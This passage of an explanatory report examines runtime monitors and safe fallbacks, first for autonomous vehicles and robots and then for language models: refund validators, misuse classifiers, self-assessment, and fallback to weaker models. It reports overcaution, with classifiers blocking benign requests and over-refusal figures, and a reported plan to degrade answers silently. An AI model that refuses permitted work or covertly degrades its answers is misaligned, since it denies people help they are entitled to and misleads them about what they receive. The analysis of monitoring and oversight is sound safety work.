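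He and Schumann later added a second network in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. The first network had a small bias on one side of the centreline. The second did better there but made large errors further out on the other side. If the active network no longer meets its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other one suits the current conditions, and uses the conventional fallback only if neither network is suitable.

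Switching between two networks should increase availability, since the second network can keep the aircraft moving where a simple fallback might stop it. The safety of the switch depends on statistical tests that show where each network performs well, and those tests may miss a condition in which both fail. In the simulator, each network already drove satisfactorily on its own because the steering controller tolerated its errors, so those runs provide little evidence of how many failures the switch would prevent.

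### Learned controllers for a pendulum and a rover

The newest of these experiments used physical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, put a neural network and its monitor on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs under ordinary Linux in one virtual machine. The monitor and the fallback controller run in the other, which alone controls the motors. A crash or break-in on the Linux side should therefore not affect the monitor or the fallback controller.

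One machine was a pendulum on a rotating arm, a harder version of the inverted pendulum in the original simplex demonstration. A small network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, balanced it. The monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, from the pendulum's state x (two angles and two speeds). Engineers choose the matrix P so that the index is below 1 only in states from which the fallback controller can recover. If the index reaches 1, the fallback takes over and keeps control until the index is below 0.1. The gap between the two limits prevents rapid switching between controllers.

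To check the boundary, Nesti and colleagues simulated many states on it while varying the pendulum's properties by 5 per cent. The fallback recovered from every state they tested, though they note that sampling can't guarantee this for all states. The guarantee also requires the monitor to test the predicted next state instead of the present one, because one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time, and report that the problem never occurred.

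The complete control loop, including the network, must finish within 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving a margin of less than 1 per cent. A slower network would miss the deadline, but the monitor also checks that the network's command is recent and can switch to the fallback if it isn't.

In the published example, someone pushed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The fallback took over and brought the pendulum back near upright, and the network then resumed control. There was no matching run without the monitor, so the example doesn't prove that the pendulum would otherwise have fallen.

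The other machine was a rover that drove through a corridor about 20 metres long, with two turns. Its network received three distances from a laser scanner and chose a speed and a turning rate. The monitor used the same distances to define three zones around the rover. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

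Nesti and colleagues tested the rover in four ways:

- They replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of 3 metres per second, aimed at a wall. The zones slowed the rover and it stopped in time.
- In a normal run, the network drove to the end of the corridor without triggering a stop.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor commanded a stop within one scanner cycle of 100 milliseconds.
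- In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, and the monitor limited its speed several times, but it finished the course without a stop.

Nesti and colleagues recorded no false alarms and no missed obstacles. But the network can't command more than 1 metre per second unless someone alters its output, so the two speed limits had no effect in normal driving. The team also kept the side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. The rover's monitor and network share one laser scanner, so a faulty scanner could make both miss an obstacle.

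The experiments show that a monitor can work fast enough on real hardware and that a modest chip can run both parts. Nesti and colleagues report no comparison of repeated runs with and without the monitor, so we can't tell how much safer it made either machine.

### A second obstacle detector for a car

In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested a monitor in a controlled comparison. Their group, which includes Sha, had surveyed fatal crashes involving automated driving, and in every case investigators had found or suspected that the car failed to detect an obstacle. The untrusted function is Apollo, a complete driving system. The monitor runs a conventional algorithm that groups laser reflections into obstacles by their geometry, without trying to recognise what each obstacle is, because a car has to avoid hitting it whatever it is.

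This monitor searches for obstacles itself, unlike the one in certified control. It applies the emergency brake if it finds an obstacle that is on a collision course and that Apollo has not reported.

An earlier analysis of the algorithm established when it is certain to detect an obstacle. For the simulated scanner, an obstacle y metres high at a distance of x metres is always detected if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

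The guarantee assumes that the obstacle is wide enough and not too close, and that the laser beams return properly. For the back of a saloon car, which the paper takes as 0.75 metres high, the guaranteed range is about 21 metres. The car must be able to stop within that distance D, so its highest safe speed is

v = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD)

where a is the braking rate and L is the delay before the car brakes. With a braking rate of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 0.1 metres, the limit is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h.

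The assumed delay is shorter than the worst measured delays, which were 38 milliseconds for detecting obstacles and 10 for deciding how to respond. Using their sum, 0.048 seconds, in the formula lowers the limit only to about 17.4 metres per second (63 km/h). Friction makes a much larger difference. Braking at 7.5 metres per second squared requires a friction coefficient of about 0.76. On glaze ice, where the coefficient is 0.14, the same formula gives a limit of about 27 km/h. The monitor therefore needs its own trustworthy friction value for its guarantee to hold in winter.

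In the simulation, the car approached a stationary vehicle at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, and from one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres. Bansal and colleagues repeated each combination ten times, which made 800 runs for each of four set-ups:

- Apollo drove without the monitor.
- Apollo crashed at the start, so the monitor braked immediately. This was the best possible braking response.
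- Apollo and the monitor both ran, but the researchers made the monitor treat the obstacle as one that Apollo had missed.
- Apollo and the monitor both ran normally.

At starting speeds below the limit, the car with the simulated missed obstacle did as well as the car that braked immediately. Above the limit, the car sometimes still stopped in time, but the guarantee no longer applied. With both parts running normally, the system was safer than Apollo alone and could still drive past the obstacle. When the monitor had to brake for a missed obstacle, the car stopped and did not complete its journey.

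This result supports the calculated speed limit, but only three of the eight speeds tested were below it. Those three speeds account for 30 combinations, and in one of these, 15 metres per second from 10 metres away, even perfect braking couldn't prevent a collision. The researchers also created the missed obstacles artificially, so the test doesn't show how many of Apollo's real errors the monitor would catch.

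Every run also contained an obstacle, so the experiment could not measure the effect of false detections on an empty road. Bansal and colleagues note that some false detections made the car brake early, which helped it stop in time. On an empty road, the same detections would only have caused needless braking.

The monitor protects only against obstacles that Apollo doesn't detect. If Apollo reports an obstacle and then steers into it, the monitor does nothing. Bansal and colleagues designed it this way because the monitor can't plan a route, and hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another car. They also ran Apollo and the monitor on the same computer, so they did not test whether a software crash in Apollo could disable the monitor.

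Bad weather makes the monitor even less useful because haze and fog weaken the laser beam. Bansal and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the speed limit to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. A 64 km/h limit would fall to about 21 and 6 km/h. If the haze or fog is too thick even for these lower speeds, the monitor can signal Apollo to find a safe place to stop, provided it has found no fault in Apollo's detection.

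### What NASA proved about the switch

A test covers only the situations someone tries. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) proves a general rule for the simplex design using a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The rule uses three conditions on the system's state. S is the safety property, such as staying a certain distance from other aircraft. M is the condition under which the untrusted controller may stay in charge. G describes states from which the fallback can safely take over.

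The designer has to prove three things:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is at least one of M and G.
2. If the system is safe when the untrusted controller is in charge, it stays safe until the next check, and at least one of M and G is then true.
3. Whenever G is true, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

If all three hold, S is always true, because the system can never reach a state where the untrusted controller has to stop but the fallback can't take over safely. The designer needs to know limits on what the untrusted controller can do between two checks, such as a maximum speed, but not how the controller works.

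One of the paper's examples involves two drones flying towards each other. The fallback moves one of them sideways until they are far enough apart to pass. If D is the required separation, A the sideways acceleration, V the maximum speed of each drone and τ the longest time between checks, the fallback must take over when the gap shrinks to

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by the separation D. If D is 50 metres, the acceleration is 4 metres per second squared, the top speed is 20 metres per second and checks run every half second, the drone needs 5 seconds to move aside. Adding the half second between checks, the gap can close at up to 40 metres per second for 5.5 seconds, which is 220 metres. The fallback must therefore take over at 270 metres to keep the 50-metre separation. With checks once a second, that distance grows to 290 metres.

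In another example, an aircraft must stay inside a circular area. The untrusted controller may fly it within an inner circle, and once the aircraft leaves that circle, the fallback turns it around and flies it back to the centre. The surrounding ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown before the next check plus the diameter of the turn. At 20 metres per second, with a check every half second and a turning radius of 40 metres, the ring must be at least 90 metres wide. In the third example, one drone brakes to keep a safe distance behind another.

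The framework can also handle a return to the untrusted controller. Slagel and colleagues prove that some possible run of the fallback restores the conditions for handing control back. The return may not happen on every flight, so the proof guarantees safety but not availability.

The proof assumes that the monitor measures the system's position and speed without error and never waits longer than the agreed time between checks. It also assumes that the aircraft moves exactly as the fallback's equations describe, so it doesn't cover a gust of wind that pushes the aircraft off course. In the two-drone example, the other drone must also keep flying straight ahead within its speed limit. If software enforces a speed limit on the untrusted controller, engineers have to trust that software too.

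Slagel and colleagues say that they don't address the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial system. Their framework gives engineers a precise list of what to establish about a real aircraft, and its formula for the time between checks is useful on its own. But the framework fits the friction monitor poorly, because no condition M based on that monitor's readings can guarantee that the network's estimate is safe.

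### How much can tests of this size show?

| System | Untrusted function | Monitor and fallback | Test | Result with and without the monitor | How often the fallback acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Predicted path against terrain; automatic pull-up | Service since 2014 | 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, by the official count; without it, ground collisions caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths | The record counts only saves, not all activations |
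| Taxiing, Cofer | Network that locates the centreline | GPS, vision and inertial estimates; slow or halt | Demonstrations with badly trained networks | Monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe; no counts | In the demonstrations; no rate |
| Taxiing, He and colleagues | Network that locates the centreline | Rules about position, heading and time; dead reckoning or stop | Flight simulator | Without a switch, about half of the runs stayed within 40 feet of the line | A 40-foot limit would trigger it in about half of those runs |
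| Pendulum, Nesti and colleagues | Learned balancing controller | Instability index; simple controller | Physical machine, pushed by hand | Recovered with the monitor; no matching run without it | Once in the published example |
| Rover, Nesti and colleagues | Learned driving controller | Distance zones; speed limits or stop | Physical rover in a corridor | No collisions with the monitor; no matching runs without it | Stopped for the box; limited speed during the simulated attack |
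| Car, Bansal and colleagues | Apollo driving system | Laser obstacle detector; emergency brake | 800 simulated runs per set-up | Safer than Apollo alone; matched ideal braking below 64 km/h when Apollo missed the obstacle | Braked for missed obstacles by design; no rate for normal driving |

Most of these tests are simulations or short trials, far too small to establish a very low failure rate. The simulated car had about 300 runs at speeds below its limit. Even if all had been independent and free of avoidable collisions, engineers could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the monitor fails in fewer than about 1 per cent of such cases. Each taxiing run in the NASA simulator took about three minutes, so a single simulator would have to run for about 17 years without a failure to show fewer than one failure in a million runs.

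More runs wouldn't help much unless they covered the right conditions. The teams mostly provoked large errors, for example by training a network only on morning images or doubling the normal speed command. A well-trained network may fail in subtler ways that the monitor misses, as happened when the simulated driver described earlier improved and its monitor's coverage fell. A realistic trial would run the same well-trained network with and without the monitor on the same routes, in good and bad weather, and count accidents, substitutions and false alarms.

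## Can the method be used for language models?

The monitors described so far check a position, a distance or a motor command. A language model produces text or a tool call, which is a structured request for another program to do something, such as send a payment or book a flight. For a language model, the monitor is a validator or filter that examines this output before it takes effect, and the default can be a refusal, a fixed reply, no action, or an answer from a weaker model.

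How far the monitor can make up for an untrusted model depends on what the monitor has to check. One line of code can compare a payment with a limit, but no short program can tell whether a paragraph about viruses would help a student or someone planning an attack.

### A refund limit

Suppose a shop lets a language model answer customers and request refunds by giving an order number and an amount in pounds. A conventional program checks each request, using illustrative limits:

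```
for each refund request (order, amount):
    r = the shop's own record of that order

    if the request has missing or extra fields:
        refer
    else if r does not exist or belongs to another customer:
        refer
    else if amount is not a number above 0:
        refer
    else if r.refunded + amount > the lower of r.paid and 100:
        refer
    else if today's total + amount > 2000:
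        refer
    else:
        pay the amount to the card used for the order

refer: pay nothing, show the customer a fixed message,
       and pass the case to a member of staff
```

The default here is to take no action and refer the case to a person. It takes effect in time because no money has moved yet, and a customer can usually wait a day for a refund. The shop can sustain it as long as its staff keep up with the queue.

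The monitor can't check whether a customer is owed a refund. If someone persuades the model to refund £80 for a coat that arrived undamaged, the monitor allows the request. But the shop can't pay out more than £2,000 a day this way, even if every request is wrong. If there are 400 requests a day and the model gets 2 per cent of them wrong, the eight wrong refunds cost at most £800. The shop can rely on the £2,000 limit without any assurance of the model, because the monitor alone enforces it. It needs evidence about the model's error rate only to decide whether losses below that limit are acceptable.

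This works only if the order record comes from a database that the model can't change. The £100 limit must apply to the total refunded on an order, because otherwise a model whose request for £250 failed could ask for £100, £100 and £50. The program must also finish one request before it checks the next, or two simultaneous requests could both use the same remaining balance. The fixed message should come from the program, since the model might wrongly tell the customer that the refund has gone through.

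The same kind of check could compare a proposed drug dose with the maximum for a patient's weight. "No action" is less safe there, because a patient who misses an insulin dose can become seriously ill. The referral therefore has to reach a clinician within a set time. Doing nothing can also be unsafe halfway through a task. If a travel assistant cancels a customer's old flight and the monitor then blocks the new one for exceeding a price limit, the customer has no flight. The monitor would have to check the new booking before allowing the cancellation.

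### When the monitor has to judge meaning

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a continuum from systems in which AI only does perception to systems in which it does everything. If a system has a specific purpose, as the refund assistant does, engineers can identify its hazards and work out how dependable it has to be. This is much harder for a general-purpose assistant. Correct answers are difficult to specify, and harm may come from the model's abilities rather than its mistakes, for example when it helps an attacker find weaknesses in software.

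Developers often try to make a language model dependable by training or instructing it to behave well. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to remain imperfect because there are huge numbers of defects, each of them rare. They conclude that systems built mostly around a language model can't be dependable without external checking, and that the checking will probably involve more AI.

Traditional software can still check the solutions to some problems that only AI can solve. For example, a short program can confirm that a school timetable has no clashes, however the model produced it. For other tasks, engineers can run several copies of the model on slightly different inputs and compare the outputs. If a model assesses loan applications, they could change only the applicant's name and see whether the decision changes.

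Neither method shows whether an answer about toxins is dangerous. For that, developers use learned classifiers, which are as hard to verify as the learned monitors for perception. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its biology classifiers as smaller AI systems in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow, develops training data from it and trains the classifier on that data. People can review the rules, which is an advantage over an ordinary training set. But the trained classifier may not follow them in every case, and nobody can trace its decisions to a particular rule.

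A learned filter can still prevent a lot of harm. But it can't easily take over the whole safety requirement the way the refund program does for the £2,000 limit, so the safety argument still depends on how the language model behaves.

The model can also assess its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each response, asking the model whether the conversation was potentially harmful. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. These percentages measure agreement with another learned classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss.

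If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7 per cent of the flags would be correct at those rates. That may be accurate enough for choosing conversations for closer review, which is one use of the priority scores. The assessment comes after the response and does not replace it with a safe default, so it is not a safe-default monitor. The model and its monitor are also the same network, so a single error in interpreting a conversation can affect both.

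### Guardrails and the hierarchy of controls

Developers often call filters of this kind "guardrails". McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, of the University of York, argue that the metaphor is misleading. A guardrail on a mountain road is a physical barrier, and engineers can calculate which vehicles it will stop at which speeds, regardless of where the driver meant to go. A classifier has to interpret its input, and there is no known threshold at which it starts to fail.

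The York researchers instead propose layered protection and a hierarchy of controls. Layered protection combines several safeguards so that one failure doesn't lead directly to harm. The hierarchy of controls comes from workplace safety, where engineers first try to remove a hazard, then replace it with something less dangerous, then put a barrier around it. Procedures and warnings come after that, and protective equipment is last.

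For the refund assistant, this order puts changing what the model can do ahead of judging what it writes. The shop removes one hazard by giving the model no way to name a bank account, so money can only return to the card that paid. It could replace cash refunds with store credit. The spending limits are a barrier, and telling the model to be careful is closer to a warning sign. A learned filter for suspicious conversations could add another layer, but the shop shouldn't need it to keep losses below £2,000 a day.

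### A weaker model as the default

Some benchmark scores for Claude Opus 5.5 are listed as "with fallback". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains the term. Classifiers check every request and everything the model reads, including files and search results. When one flags a request, the system can run it again on a less capable model. Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for higher-risk cybersecurity, and to Opus 5 for sensitive biology and for some work on developing advanced language models. The system refuses outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning.

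This is a form of substitution that resembles the simplex architecture, with a weaker model in place of the safety controller. But the weaker model is considered safer because it can do less, and nobody has proved it correct. It is also a language model, with its own safeguards that may block the request too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses this to make a safety argument. For cybersecurity, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language-model classifier. The probe and the classifier together decide whether to block. These classifiers triggered consistently across all the tests of offensive ability, so Opus 4.8 effectively did the tasks. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion depends on how well the classifiers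 cover real requests, which may differ from the tests. The standard is also relative, since the result is acceptable only if the help Opus 4.8 gives is acceptable.

Many of the design questions from the friction monitor return here:

- **Flags.** Users see a notice, and the response names the model that answered. Anthropic had first planned to degrade some answers about developing language models without telling anyone, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports. After protests it switched to a visible fallback. A researcher who didn't know about the substitution could have mistaken the weaker answers for the model's best work.
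- **Latches.** In Anthropic's own apps, a conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. For developers who use fallbacks in their own software, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a similar rule that lasts about an hour.
- **Capacity.** If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer's software receives a refusal instead. As with Waymo's remote staff, the default can fail when many requests need it at once.
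- **Timing.** A classifier may trigger after the model has begun to answer. If the system streams text to the user as it writes, the weaker model continues from the partial answer, and the user has already seen the beginning. If the system holds the answer until it is complete, it can discard the rejected part.

### How often do the filters reject acceptable requests?

Anthropic publishes two kinds of figure that are easy to confuse. One is the over-refusal rate, the share of benign but sensitive requests that the model itself declines. The system card compares it with the share of harmful requests to which the model responded without helping. The first figure in each pair is for the model alone, and the second is for the claude.ai app, which adds written instructions:

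| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67%, 99.53% | 0%, 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34%, 98.54% | 0.09%, 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67%, 99.20% | 0.59%, 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94%, 99.54% | 0.01%, 0.59% |

The instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, they cut unsafe responses from about 5.3 to 0.5 per 100 harmful requests, while the model needlessly refused about one in 300 benign requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives similarly low over-refusal rates for the 2025 models: 0.23 per cent for Opus 4.5, 0.13 for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic changes its tests between releases, so small differences between years are weak evidence that the models differ.

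Anthropic ran the 2026 tests without its external classifiers, so these apparently excellent rates reflect refusals that the model itself learned. They are evidence about the learned component, not about a monitor.

The classifiers rejected far more. Anthropic stated that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions with Fable 5 involved a fallback to the weaker model. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, recorded a fallback in about 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly on science questions. In June, a reporter at Understanding AI triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?"

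Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In biology, the system therefore almost always gave its default. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks. It says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and sensitive research content, but the announcement gives no figure for coverage. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a looser threshold.

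How often the classifiers trigger also varies between models. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that they triggered on 42 per cent of one benchmark for Fable 5, but only 5 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic accepts a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5, so Fable 5.1's classifiers still block more harmless work.

How much a false alarm lowers performance depends on the default. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 with two different defaults. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18 per cent when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the rejected questions, and 55.56 per cent when each refusal counted as a failure. The classifiers were the same, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38 per cent of all the questions in the set. Across the whole Vals index, the choice of default changed the score by only 0.22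 points, because few of the other questions triggered a classifier.

### When a refusal is not safe

A language model that refuses to answer can't give dangerous instructions, but refusal may be an unsafe default when someone needs the answer. For example, a parent might ask how much paracetamol is dangerous for a small child who has just swallowed some tablets, and a would-be poisoner could ask almost the same question. Refusing to answer denies help to the poisoner, but may also delay urgent help for the parent's child.

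A fixed reply is better here, such as an instruction to call the emergency services or a poison centre at once, with the number. Doctors can review the text beforehand, and no learned component has to get the dose right. The monitor doesn't have to detect an emergency if the developer adds the message to every refusal of a medical question. A weaker model might give more specific advice, but that advice could be wrong.

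Developers have to set this up themselves. By default, when Anthropic's classifiers reject a request sent through its programming interface, the app receives a refusal, which contains no text if the model has not begun to write. The refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, with a marker giving the reason for stopping. A health app that checks only for errors could show the parent a blank screen.

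Refusing people who will go ahead anyway can also cause harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection, but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. That detail could prevent an infection in someone who has already decided to inject, but it might make injecting seem easier to someone who is still undecided. The text of the request may not show which of them is asking.
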